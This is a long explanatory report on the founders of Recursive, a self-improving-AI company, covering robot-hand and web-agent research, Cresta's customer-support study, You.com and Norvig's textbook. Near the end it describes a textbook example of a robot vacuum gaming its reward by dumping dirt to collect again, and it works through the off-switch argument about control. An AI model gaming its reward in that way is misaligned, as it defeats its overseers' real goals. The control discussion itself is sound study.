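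The researchers trained networks for eight simple shapes, including a cone, a cube and a pyramid, and tested them on 480 webcam pictures. The average error across the shapes was about 1.0 cm when the object was alone, 1.2 cm with other objects on the table, and 1.6 cm when one of them partly hid it. The worst result was 3.2 cm, for a partly hidden tetrahedron. The error on simulated pictures was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the gap between simulated and real pictures had narrowed but not closed. The researchers tried several training settings and reported the best network each time, so a new user would probably get slightly worse results.

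This was accurate enough for a robot to pick things up. Using two of the most reliable networks, a one-armed robot grasped the target in 38 of 40 trials, some in very cluttered scenes. It also picked out a can of Spam from other groceries in 9 of 10 trials, although the network had never seen the other groceries in training. Only the vision was learned. Standard software planned the arm's movements, and the researchers had specified the grasp.

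They then left out one kind of variation at a time. These are the average errors on real pictures, in centimetres.

| Training pictures | Object alone | With other objects | Partly hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All variations | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random noise in the image | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Camera always in the same place | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distracting objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

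Adding distracting objects to the training images helped most by far. A network trained only on images with one object on the table made much larger errors when there was a second. Varying the camera position helped a little, and adding image noise made almost no difference.

Surfaces and lighting mattered too, but Tobin and colleagues varied them together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. With 10,000 training pictures, accuracy fell sharply when the program used fewer than 1,000 combinations of surfaces and lighting. With enough simulated pictures, a network that started from random weights did nearly as well as one already trained on ImageNet, the photograph database Socher worked on. The researchers had expected to need the ImageNet training.

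Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine had already used randomization to train a drone to avoid collisions in simulated corridors, with about 200 mostly realistic surface textures, and other groups had varied the friction in their simulators. Tobin and colleagues added evidence that randomization worked for a task needing precision, and that the textures did not have to be realistic at all. Google Research's *Closing the Simulation-to-Reality Gap for Deep Robotic Learning* described the method's success as limited to relatively simple tasks, such as grasping brightly coloured rectangular objects. The tasks were simple, but the shapes were more varied than that suggests. In his thesis, *Real-World Robotic Perception and Control Using Synthetic Data*, Tobin later generated millions of random objects and trained one network to grasp many different things without a 3D model of each.

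### OpenAI's robot hand

For its next robot, OpenAI varied the physics as well as the pictures. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a target orientation. Once the block was within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the hand got a new one. A trial ended when the hand reached 50 targets, dropped the block, or spent more than 80 seconds on one target.

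The simulator could not reproduce the hand's soft rubber fingertips or its stretching tendons. So the researchers changed the friction by up to 30% in either direction and the weights of the parts by up to half, added delays to the motors, and gave the block small random pushes. The control network learned by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step was

r = d_before − d_after

where d is the angle between the block's position and the target. A movement that brings the block from 1.0 to 0.7 radians away therefore earns 0.3. Reaching the target earned 5 more, and dropping the block cost 20. The simulator calculated all of this without a person watching.

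The network also had a memory, which let it adjust to the hand it was controlling. After the network had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the memory's contents were enough to tell whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. On the real hand, the median number of successes was 13 with the memory and about 3 without it.

The researchers trained versions of the network with less variation and ran each one ten times on the real hand. The next table shows the results.

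| Variation in training | Median successes in a row |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 13 |
| Everything except sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Everything except friction, weight and other physical properties | 2 |
| Everything except delays, random pushes and similar effects | 2 |
| None | 0 |

Results differed widely between trials. With full variation, the best trial reached the limit of 50 successes and the worst ended after one. The median in simulation was 50, so a large gap between simulation and reality remained here too. The network also learned much more slowly with variation, needing about 100 years of simulated practice to do as well as it did after about 3 years in an unvarying simulator. The 100 years took 50 hours because 6,144 processor cores ran the simulations in parallel.

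The hand often broke, and repairs changed how it behaved. It managed a median of five turns with an eight-sided prism and only a few with a ball, perhaps because nobody had varied the properties that affect rolling. MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself to rotate* (2018) called the hand far too clumsy for a factory or warehouse but the research promising.

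Tobin's exact contribution to the project is hard to establish because the paper lists its 16 authors alphabetically. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning dexterity* (2018), lists the same people in a different order with Tobin first, so he probably either played a leading part or wrote most of the post. The central idea came directly from his 2017 paper, which the hand's researchers cite for it.

Tobin was not an author of the more famous sequel, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), and is not on its list of what each member of the robotics team did. Akkaya and colleagues replaced the hand-chosen ranges of variation with automatic domain randomization, which starts from a single simulated environment and widens the ranges as the network improves. ACCEL later used a similar principle to keep its levels near the edge of a learner's ability. Akkaya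 and colleagues compared their method with Clune's AI-generating algorithms and thanked him for comments on a draft.

When they ran the 2018 network again on the updated hand, its median fell from 13 successes to 2. On the block task, with the same training time and computing power, a new network trained with hand-chosen ranges reached a median of 1 success, while one trained with automatic ranges reached 11.5.

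The Rubik's cube results were weaker than the publicity suggested. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to carry out the moves. In ten trials of the same 43-step sequence, the best network, after months of training, completed at least half the sequence in six trials and all of it in two. It also relied on a special cube with sensors that reported the angle of each face. When it had to get those angles from cameras, it completed half the sequence in two trials and never finished. After two weeks of training, neither the network with hand-chosen ranges nor one with automatic ranges ever got halfway. Much of the improvement therefore came from training for longer and on more computers.

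OpenAI closed the robotics team soon afterwards. Oitzman (2021) reported in *OpenAI abandons robotics research* that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had revealed this on a podcast, and *Bye Bye Bots* gives his reason as a lack of data. Simulation was supposed to provide as much data as anyone wanted, and in *Generalizing from simulation*, Peng, Pinto, Tobin and others at OpenAI had called randomized simulators increasingly likely to be the most important route to general-purpose robots. But a simulator offers unlimited practice only at tasks that someone has already built into it, and building the cube alone had been a large project.

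Bob McGrew, who worked on both versions of the hand, makes a similar point in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He says the team spent years teaching a robot to solve one specific problem, whereas language models and better vision networks now give robots a head start on tasks in general. The older approach continues, though. *Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer* (2026) traces a line from OpenAI's hand to the more agile DeXtreme and to two-handed manipulation. OpenAI is recruiting for robotics again, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*.

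### World of Bits

According to Amplify Partners, Shi left a Stanford doctorate on reinforcement learning unfinished, joined OpenAI in its early days and led its research on computer-using agents. The main result was *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), a platform on which agents practise using the web. Shi, credited as Tianlin Shi, is listed first of the paper's five authors, and the Stanford professor Percy Liang is listed last.

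Reinforcement learning had done well on video games at the time, but games are less varied than the websites people make for each other. An agent that can see a screen, move a mouse and press keys can in principle use any website. In World of Bits, the agent receives each page both as an image and as a structured list of its parts, such as headings, buttons and text boxes. It then chooses where to move the mouse, when to click and which keys to press.

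The simplest tasks used about a hundred miniature web pages that the researchers wrote themselves. Each page had an instruction, such as to click a certain button or choose a date, and a short piece of code checked whether the agent had done so. These pages take little computing power to run and give a clear score, but they are not much like the web that people use.

Shi and colleagues needed a large number of varied tasks on real websites. They paid people online to write questions that a website could answer, and to demonstrate finding the answers with a mouse and keyboard. Real websites kept changing, so the researchers recorded the data that passed between the browser and the website during these demonstrations, and the agent could then practise on a stored copy. The copy is only approximate, because a link that nobody followed during the recording may lead to a page that wasn't saved.

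The agents learned in two stages. The first was behavioural cloning, in which a network looks at the page as it was at each moment of a demonstration and learns to predict what the person did next. Training reduces

L = −log π(a | s)

where s is what was on the screen, a is the person's action, and π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action. The second stage was reinforcement learning.

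The order matters because most web tasks give no reward until the end. Suppose a form takes ten correct actions in a row, and an untrained agent has a 1 in 20 chance of getting each one right (these numbers are invented). It would complete the form about once in ten trillion attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. If copying people raises the chance to 80% per action, the agent succeeds in about 11% of attempts and earns rewards it can learn from through reinforcement learning. At 95% per action, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

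Agents trained this way completed a range of the tasks but still performed far worse than people. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), including Shi, blamed this on a shortage of rewards, since one wrong click can ruin a whole booking. They also found that agents which copied a few demonstrations tended to learn them too literally. Their program instead took a rough outline from each demonstration, such as "click on a text box, then type something", and let the agent explore only within outlines of that kind. It matched behavioural cloning with less than a hundredth as many demonstrations.

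Later researchers trained agents without demonstrations. The agent in *Learning to Navigate the Web* trained on instructions that another program generated, and it scored 100% on several of the difficult World of Bits tasks. The forms it filled in had up to 100 elements and allowed 14 million different instructions.

Shi's investors say his work helped shape modern digital agents, and some independent evidence supports this. A developer of WebShop, a later benchmark in which agents shop online, named the World of Bits platform as a core inspiration in reading notes of the same title (2022). But large language models contributed at least as much to current agents, by giving them background knowledge such as what a booking form is for.

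The 2017 tasks are now too easy to be a useful test of the best agents. Agents now work on live websites instead of miniature pages and stored copies, and companies sell them as products. TWIML's *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025) describes Operator, an OpenAI agent that navigates websites, alongside others for research and programming. By then Tobin had returned to OpenAI and was leading research on agents, the field Shi had worked in eight years earlier. He said reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps had enabled the newer agents to recover from mistakes, which Shi's agents had great difficulty doing.

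### Cheap practice and automatic scoring

Both the hand and the web agents improved because people had built environments where they could make many attempts easily and a program could score each one. In the hand's simulator, an attempt had at most 50 targets, with up to eight seconds for each, so it could last no longer than 400 seconds. The 100 years of practice must therefore have included at least about eight million attempts.

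AI research allows far fewer experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting agent from Clune's group, took two weeks to complete 80 rounds on its main benchmark, and each round produced at most a few new agents to learn from. The comparison is a little unfair, because the hand started out knowing nothing, while the agent uses a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Like the demonstrations in World of Bits, that training makes early success likely enough for trial and error to be useful. Even so, a system that can run only a few hundred experiments has to choose them much more carefully than one that can run millions.

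Testing ideas on small models before large ones can make research cheaper. The small model then serves as a simulator with its own reality gap, because a change that helps a small network may not help a large one. As a partial remedy, Tobin's work suggests trying each idea on many small models with different data, sizes and starting weights, and keeping only the ideas that help nearly all of them. This would probably remove many flukes. But randomization protects only against differences that somebody thought to include, as the hand's trouble with the ball suggests, and a model a hundred times larger than any tested may well differ in some way that nobody varied.

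Scoring is the harder part to carry over. In the podcast episode *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why Reinforcement Learning is the Future*, listed on Podchaser, Tobin called "you get what you optimize for" perhaps the main lesson of machine learning. Some research has a score nearly as clear as the angle of a block, such as the time it takes to train a model to a given accuracy. Tobin and Shi's approach should work well there if the experiments are cheap enough. Much other research has no such score. Amplify Partners wants AI to earn rewards for results that are interesting and new, but no short piece of code can check for that the way it can check whether an agent clicked the right button.

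A clear score can mislead researchers as well. While testing the hand, OpenAI's team noticed that one engineer kept getting much better results than everyone else with the same network. He turned out to have a faster laptop, which hid a timing bug that was slowing the hand down for the others. A program that kept only the best-scoring experiments would have kept his and missed the bug. Once the team fixed the bug, everyone's results improved.

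## Companies and products the founders built

Four of Recursive's co-founders have also built products for paying customers. Tim Shi co-founded Cresta, which sells AI software to call centres. Richard Socher founded MetaMind and You.com, and in between worked on AI products at Salesforce, where Caiming Xiong also worked on them. Josh Tobin co-founded Gantry before returning to OpenAI to work on its agents. Selling to customers is in some ways a tougher test than a benchmark, since customers stop paying for software that only works in a demonstration. But their decisions also depend on price and timing, and companies seldom publish a comparison with what would have happened without the product. Three economists very probably made that comparison for Cresta.

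### How Cresta started

Cresta grew out of an attempt to sell online courses. Sebastian Thrun, the founder of the education company Udacity, employed salespeople who answered prospective students' questions by online chat. According to Cresta's *The Shape of Work to Come*, Thrun and one of his Stanford students collected transcripts of the chats and noted which ones had ended in a course sign-up. A machine-learning system then picked out the most effective replies to common questions, and Thrun deployed it alongside the salespeople.

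The student was probably Zayd Enam, who left his doctorate to start Cresta. In Madrona's *Cresta Co-founder Zayd Enam on Using AI to Empower People*, he attributed the opportunity to "schlep blindness", the habit of overlooking problems because they are tedious. Cresta dates its founding to 2017 and lists Thrun, Enam and Shi as its co-founders. Shi became its chief technology officer.

Cresta's first product, Agent Assist, suggested replies to call-centre workers while they chatted with customers. Cresta first deployed it in 2018 at Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software. In 2019, about three years before ChatGPT's release, Cresta began using a system based on OpenAI's GPT-2 with Fortune 500 customers, according to *Tim Shi* (2025), a podcast interview by Venture with Grace. Shi's biography for the HumanX conference calls Cresta one of the first companies to deploy generative AI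 in business, which is plausible given how new GPT-2 was.

GPT-2 often lost track of a conversation, so letting it answer customers directly would have been reckless. Cresta's product suggested replies instead, and a person read each one before sending it. This was less ambitious than World of Bits, Shi's earlier platform for training agents to use websites on their own, but people could use it right away.

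Early reports from customers were positive but imprecise. In a New York Times article that Cresta quotes on its website, an executive at the used-car dealer CarMax described an improvement of about 10% in response time, sales and the length of chats. The quoted passage includes no comparison group, and CarMax had chosen to extend the trial.

### The customer-support study

Much better evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 customer-support workers at a large American software company. The economists name neither that company nor the supplier of the AI assistant. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the economists did not have permission to identify the client.

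The assistant was almost certainly Cresta's. The paper thanks Enam and Thrun, two of Cresta's three co-founders, and the podcast's description of Shi's interview presents Cresta's work as featured in the study. The client may have been Intuit, which fits the paper's description of a Fortune 500 company selling software to small American businesses. But Cresta had started at Intuit two years before the client's first pilot in August 2020, so if the client was Intuit, the pilot must have been in another department. The client's identity doesn't change what the results mean for Cresta.

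The assistant read the chat live and offered the worker suggested replies and links to technical documents. Its developers had further trained one of OpenAI's GPT models on past conversations. Labels recorded whether each conversation had solved the problem, how long it had taken, and whether one of the client's best workers had handled it. The model could therefore learn habits that are hard to write down as rules, such as asking a few more questions before diagnosing the problem.

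The client could not give everyone the assistant at once because each worker needed a three-hour training session, only two people gave the sessions, and the client had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so that enough people were free to answer customers. In October 2020 about 5% of the workers on an average team had the assistant, and by January 2021 about 70% did. This gradual rollout let the economists compare workers who had the assistant with workers doing the same job in the same month without it.

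They estimated the effect with the formula

yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β·AIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is the number of problems that worker i solved per hour in month t.
- δₜ allows for anything that affected everyone that month, such as the tax season.
- αᵢ allows for lasting differences between workers.
- AIᵢₜ is 1 if the worker had the assistant that month and 0 if not, so β is the effect of having it.
- Xᵢₜ records how long the worker had been in the job, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained.

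Suppose one worker gets the assistant and goes from 2.0 to 2.6 problems an hour over three months, while a similar colleague without it goes from 1.8 to 2.1 (these numbers are invented). The assistant's estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 problems an hour, because the first worker would probably have improved by 0.3 without it.

Workers with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for workers who never had it, a gap of 0.8. But the workers who got the assistant were already solving 2.0 an hour before they got it. After the economists adjusted for individual workers and their experience, the estimated gain was 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%. This is close to the 14% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in the 2023 version, before the analysis was improved.

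Most of the benefit went to people who were new to the job or had been doing it badly.

| Workers | Gain in problems solved per hour |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.30 (15%) |
| Lowest-skilled fifth | 0.5 (36%) |
| Highest-skilled fifth | None |
| Less than a month in the job | 0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | None |

Workers who had the assistant from their first day were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that workers who never had it took eight to ten months to reach. The assistant seems to have passed on the best workers' methods, which would explain why it helped those workers so little. They became slightly worse at solving problems and satisfying customers, perhaps because accepting a suggestion was easier than thinking of a better answer.

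New workers also appear to have learned from it. When the software failed and no suggestions appeared, people who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it, especially those who had used it longer.

The average chat, which had lasted 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more chats at the same time. Service did not obviously get worse, as the share of problems solved and customer survey scores barely changed.

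### Limits of the study

Managers chose who got the assistant and when, so the comparison was not a proper experiment. If they picked people who were about to improve for other reasons, the estimate would be too high. The economists checked this in two ways. First, they looked at the August 2020 pilot, in which the client had randomly given the assistant to about half of some 50 workers. The gains were similar, but the economists could identify only the 22 workers who received it, so they had to compare them with other colleagues instead of the real control group. Second, they based an estimate on the date each team started using the assistant, which managers had less reason to choose according to individual performance. That gave a gain of 0.55 problems an hour. The assistant very likely helped, but the exact figure of 15% is less certain.

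The study covers one company over several months, and the economists had no data on wages, hiring or the total number of jobs. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a newer field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, points out another limit, that the chats were unusually long and technical. Help may be worth more with a broken payroll program than with a late parcel.

Nobody compared Cresta's assistant with an ordinary GPT model, which is a more important gap for judging Shi. OpenAI's model, Cresta's extra training and the software around the model all contributed to the gain, but the study cannot show how much each contributed. It also cannot separate Shi's work from that of Cresta's other engineers.

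The economists worry that later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from if the best workers stop coming up with their own answers. Those workers' conversations are its training data, and the workers followed its suggestions more often over time. Recursive will have a similar problem if its self-improving system learns mainly from its own output, which is one reason Jeff Clune and Tim Rocktäschel put so much effort into keeping variety.

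### Cresta's sale to Salesforce

Enam stepped down as Cresta's chief executive in 2023. *Cresta Selects AI Heavyweight as New CEO* (Stephen, 2023) reports that the reason was unclear. His successor, Ping Wu, had helped build Google's call-centre business. In 2024 Cresta began selling AI agents that talk to customers directly, but it still sold products that help human workers.

Wu explained the combination in *Why AI Will Create Abundance and Transform Customer Experience*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, one of Cresta's investors. A self-driving car is of little use until it can do the whole journey, but a call centre can automate the easy conversations and leave the rest to people. The company can then watch those people work to learn what to automate next. Wu used to believe in building only the automated product, but changed his mind after running into real call centres, where calls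 can last for hours and many of the computer systems have no interface for other software. Workers operate them by clicking around a screen. Shi had been training agents for that sort of job in 2017, although Wu talks about working with customers to build proper connections to the old systems.

By April 2026 Cresta had more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, and its customers included United Airlines and Marriott. Salesforce announced in November that it had agreed to buy the company. According to Dina (2026), *Salesforce to buy voice AI start-up Cresta for a reported $2.7bn*, Salesforce's reason was that voice is "where service is hardest to get right". Salesforce did not disclose the price, but a person familiar with the deal told The Information it was $2.7 billion (*Salesforce Acquires Startup Cresta for $2.7 Billion*).

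That is a good result for a nine-year-old company that had been worth about $1.6 billion in 2025, but Sierra, a much younger rival run by Salesforce's former co-chief executive Bret Taylor, has done far better. Sierra was raising money at a $30 billion valuation in the same month, according to *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its revenue was over $400 million, roughly four times Cresta's, and its valuation was about eleven times as high. Investors valued Sierra's faster growth and focus on automation more highly than Cresta's earlier start and the independent study behind it.

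### MetaMind and Salesforce

Cresta will be the second company from this group to become part of Salesforce. Socher started the first, MetaMind, in 2014, soon after finishing his doctorate, and Xiong joined that year. MetaMind's service let customers train a neural network to classify pictures or text by uploading labelled examples, without writing code.

Salesforce bought MetaMind in April 2016 and closed its public service within about two months. MetaMind was less than two years old, so Salesforce was probably paying more for its researchers and technology than for its customers. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, had been one of MetaMind's first investors, which makes the sale weaker evidence of outside demand.

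Socher became Salesforce's chief scientist. The company sells software for tracking customers and sales, and in September 2016 it began adding AI features under the name Einstein. One feature estimates which potential customers are most likely to buy, so salespeople know whom to call first. Another, Einstein Vision, was similar to MetaMind's original service and let a company train a network to recognise its own products in photographs.

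By 2020 Salesforce was reporting more than 80 billion Einstein predictions a day, a scale few academic researchers ever have to deal with. The figure does not measure how accurate the predictions were or whether anyone acted on them. Socher's group can take only part of the credit for Einstein, because Salesforce had assembled it from several companies it had bought.

Socher left in 2020. Xiong stayed, eventually leading applied research, until he co-founded Recursive. In 2022 his group released CodeGen, a language model anyone could download that wrote programs from instructions in plain English. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but Recursive's plan depends on AI that writes code, which Xiong was working on before ChatGPT came out.

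### You.com's move from people to machines

Socher founded You.com in 2020 with Bryan McCann, who was first author on the Natural Language Decathlon, a paper about giving ten language tasks to one network. They set out to build a search engine that summarized what it found. Socher told Thought Economics that people now had too much information rather than too little.

Users did not want the summaries and asked for a page more like Google's, with bluer and more prominent links. When You.com put an AI summary at the top of the results, they scrolled past it. The company asked why, and users said they had mistaken the summary for an advertisement, although You.com had none, because Google puts its advertisements at the top.

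No benchmark would have caught this, because the summaries might have scored very well on accuracy and completeness while nobody was reading them. You.com found the cause only by asking people, which is a problem for any company that wants software to do its research without human help.

You.com eventually dropped the traditional results page and put the language model in front, but ChatGPT had by then won most of the public's attention. You.com had released its chatbot in late December 2022, about two weeks after Perplexity, a rival startup, opened its AI search engine to the public. You.com had tried out smaller language-model features before either release, so whether it was the first platform to build a large language model directly into a search engine, as Thought Economics says, depends on what counts.

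You.com now sells searches mainly to other AI systems. A language model's training data stops at a certain date, so to answer a question about this week's news, a program can search You.com and pass the results to the model, which can then cite them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, and Rocktäschel helped introduce it in 2020.

Selling to developers suited Socher better than selling to the public. He thinks You.com cared about accuracy "almost too much" for the consumer market, where rivals released less accurate products and marketed them harder. Business customers can run the same questions through several services and compare the answers. His interviewer said You.com was over 10% more accurate than its best competitor and that its response time was under a fifth of the nearest competitor's. Neither says in the interview which test produced these figures, though Socher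 says the company publishes comparisons that anyone can check.

In September 2025 You.com raised $100 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Perplexity, which had kept its focus on consumers, was reportedly worth about $20 billion at the time. You.com's shift away from consumers probably saved the company, but it also left the larger consumer market to others.

### Socher's two chief-executive posts and AIX Ventures

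Socher still runs You.com alongside Recursive. He comes closest to explaining this in the same interview, where he says You.com "never quite had the funding" to build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. That is a good reason to start a separate company, because investors who had backed a search business might not have wanted to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on self-improving AI, and new investors could fund the research without buying a share of the search business.

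It does not explain how one person does both jobs. Recursive has seven other founders and Tobin as chief technology officer, so Socher may be able to leave much of the technical work to them. But the two companies could easily need him at the same time, and their interests could conflict. For instance, Recursive's software will have to look up a lot of published research. If Recursive bought those searches from You.com, Socher would be responsible for getting a good price for both the buyer and the seller.

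He has a similar double role in Recursive's funding, because AIX Ventures, the investment firm he helps manage, put money into the company. Venture capital firms sometimes back businesses their own partners start, but such an investment is not an independent judgment of the founder. The investments by GV and Greycroft, which led the round, are better evidence that outsiders found the plan convincing.

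AIX also shows how small this world is. Its partners have included Christopher Manning, who supervised Socher's doctorate, and Pieter Abbeel, who supervised Tobin's.

### Gantry

Tobin founded Gantry with Vicki Cheung, another early OpenAI employee. The company dealt with what happens to AI models after their release. It came out of stealth in 2022 with $28.3 million in funding from investors including Amplify Partners, which later backed Recursive.

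Gantry's software helped customers catch a common problem, in which a model that did well in testing gets worse in use without anyone noticing. It recorded the inputs and outputs of a customer's model, looked for changes that could cause mistakes, and helped the customer choose examples for retraining. For example, a shop might train a network to recognise damaged goods from photographs taken in its warehouse, then let shoppers send in pictures from their phones. The network starts making mistakes because the lighting and angles are different, but it still returns an answer every time.

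This is another form of the reality gap Tobin studied in robotics. Domain randomization is meant to prepare a network for unfamiliar conditions, while Gantry's customers wanted to know when such preparation had failed. Recursive will need a similar way to detect failures, because a change that improves an AI system on its developers' tests may still make it worse at other things.

How Gantry ended is unclear. Tobin was back at OpenAI by February 2025, and any sale or closure of the company attracted little attention. Its market had changed after ChatGPT, as many businesses stopped training their own small models and paid to use a large lab's model instead. That left them with much less to monitor and retrain, which may have hurt Gantry, but this is only a guess.

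### Tobin's second period at OpenAI

Among OpenAI's products, deep research has the clearest record of Tobin's involvement. It is an agent in ChatGPT that reads web pages for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) credits Tobin as one of 13 people under "Leadership", an alphabetical list that also includes Sam Altman, the chief executive. The research leads were Isa Fulford and Zhiqing Sun.

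So Tobin had a senior position on the project, but he was not its lead researcher. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* describes him and Fulford as the product leads. He was also one of four people in the launch video, according to *Agents Go Deep*. Recursive's investors also connect him with OpenAI's programming agent Codex and with ChatGPT agent, but they describe his role in different ways and the evidence for it is weaker. ChatGPT agent did build on deep research, and in July 2025 it gave deep research a browser that could see pages as a person does.

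Many developers at the time built research agents with fixed steps. A program might always search, then read five pages, then summarize them, calling a language model at each stage. OpenAI instead trained a version of its o3 model by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks, and let it choose each step. The model learned to make a plan, follow it and backtrack when a line of enquiry produced nothing useful. Socher describes the same change in the history of language processing, where training replaced something that people used to design.

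At its launch the agent scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of more than 3,000 expert-level questions. OpenAI's earlier o1 model had scored 9.1%, but the comparison slightly favors the agent because it could search the web and run code during the test and o1 apparently could not. On GAIA, a test of practical questions, the agent scored 67.4% on a single attempt, compared with the previous best of 63.6%. OpenAI had to block several websites during the GAIA test because the answers had leaked online. The best models now score far higher on both benchmarks, so these results are useful only as a measure of progress in early 2025.

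A less noticed result may be more useful to Recursive. OpenAI asked experts to estimate how long professional tasks would take a person and how much the work was worth. The agent's success rate was more closely related to a task's value than to the hours it would take, and OpenAI concluded that different things are difficult for models and for people. If that holds for AI research, a company can't tell which parts of the work to automate first by looking at what takes its scientists longest.

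The first version also sometimes invented facts, had trouble distinguishing authoritative sources from rumours, and often failed to convey uncertainty, all of which would be serious faults in a scientist. OpenAI expected to fix these problems quickly. They would matter more in a self-improving system, which would act on its own conclusions, than in a ChatGPT report, which a person can read and ignore.

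### From selling products to running a research company

Cresta and You.com each gave customers a limited product within about a year and changed it after seeing how people used it. Recursive, by contrast, raised $650 million before it had anything to sell, and its software's first job is to improve itself. The company won't have customers to correct it in the early stages, so the founders will have to find other ways to notice their mistakes.

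Much of their experience as entrepreneurs also comes from applying models that others trained. Cresta relied on OpenAI's GPT models, and You.com could not afford to compete at the frontier. Tobin's work at OpenAI, Rocktäschel's at Google DeepMind and Yuandong Tian's at Meta help make up for this, but their employers paid for the computers. A single cloud contract takes up most of the money Recursive has raised, and the founders would lose the company if they had a long run of failed experiments.

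The founders do know how long it takes to turn a promising model into a dependable product. Cresta needed about two years to get from its first customer to the large rollout that the economists studied, even though its software only made suggestions. Socher's promise of consumer products within quarters looks optimistic by comparison, although AI now does much of the programming and can shorten the work.

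Survivorship bias probably makes the founders' record look better than it should. Investors chose these people partly because their earlier companies had done well, and researchers with equally good publications whose startups failed are much less likely to raise $650 million. The record is therefore not evidence of how often strong researchers make good founders. Even within the group, successes are easier to research. Cresta and You.com have valuations, customers and press releases, while little information remains about Gantry.

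The customer-support study has the same weakness. The economists had three million chats to analyse because the client ran a small pilot, presumably liked the results, and then bought the assistant for more than 1,600 workers. A client whose pilot had failed would have stopped at about 25 workers, too few for a comparable study. The 15% gain is therefore a reasonable estimate for a company where Cresta's assistant suited the work, but probably too high for the average company that tried such an assistant.

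## Peter Norvig's writing and the founders' arguments about risk

Peter Norvig, Recursive's reported adviser, has influenced AI more through his teaching and writing than through any one invention. He has also argued in public about questions that matter to the company, such as whether machines will improve suddenly or gradually. Two of the founders, Jeff Clune and Richard Socher, have explained in writing why they think self-improving AI is worth the risk.

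### NASA, Google and an online class

Norvig earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, with a thesis on how a program could draw inferences from a text. He lists teaching and research posts after that, then jobs at Sun Microsystems and two smaller software companies. In 1998 he became head of the Computational Sciences division at NASA's Ames Research Center. There he helped write the official report on the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one program gave thruster data in imperial units and another read them as metric.

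He moved to Google in 2001. According to the Computer History Museum's *Dr. Peter Norvig*, he was responsible for the core web search algorithms from 2002 to 2005 and then became director of research. A speaker biography, O'Reilly's *Fireside chat with Peter Norvig and Kavya Kopparapu*, calls him the manager responsible for answering more queries than anyone else in history, which is probably true but would have been true of anyone in that job.

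In 2011 Norvig and Sebastian Thrun put their Stanford introduction to AI online for free. Point Blue's *Peter Norvig* says 160,000 students signed up and that the class helped start the wave of massive online courses. Only about 23,000 people finished it, but that is still far more than a professor could teach in a lecture hall over a career. Thrun went on to found Udacity, whose sales chats later led to Cresta, Tim Shi's company.

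### The textbook he wrote with Stuart Russell

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Norvig and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, came out in 1995 and reached its fourth edition in 2020. O'Reilly says it has 94% of the textbook market, but that figure dates from 2018 and may have come from Norvig himself. Other sources also call it the standard text.

The book gave a scattered field a common framework. Russell and Norvig described chess programs, route planners and robots as agents that take in information and act to maximize some measure of performance. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview in Estonian, Russell says that the framework was useful but that he missed a flaw in it, which is that people cannot fit everything they care about into one measure. The textbook's own example is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for the dirt it collects, so its best strategy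 is to dump the dirt back on the floor and collect it again.

The fourth edition discusses self-improving machines in a chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety. It quotes the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Russell and Norvig are sceptical about the speed. They point out that other technologies have followed an S-shaped curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, and that some problems may be too hard for any amount of computing. They also argue that thinking is only part of science, since a superhuman physicist would still have to raise the money for a bigger particle collider, build it and wait for the data.

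The point about colliders is a good objection to expecting quick cures and new physics, which Recursive hopes to reach later. It is weaker against the company's first goal, because AI experiments run on computers. A self-improving system could run them without waiting for anyone to build a laboratory, although the computing would still cost money.

On control, the fourth edition proposes that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot assistant is considering a plan whose value to its owner could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. If the robot goes ahead, it can expect +10 on average. If it asks first, there is a 40% chance that the owner dislikes the plan and switches the robot off, which is worth 0, and a 60% chance that the owner likes it, in which case the average value is +30. Asking is therefore worth

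0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18

The robot does better by leaving the off switch working. If it were certain of the plan's value, it would gain nothing by asking.

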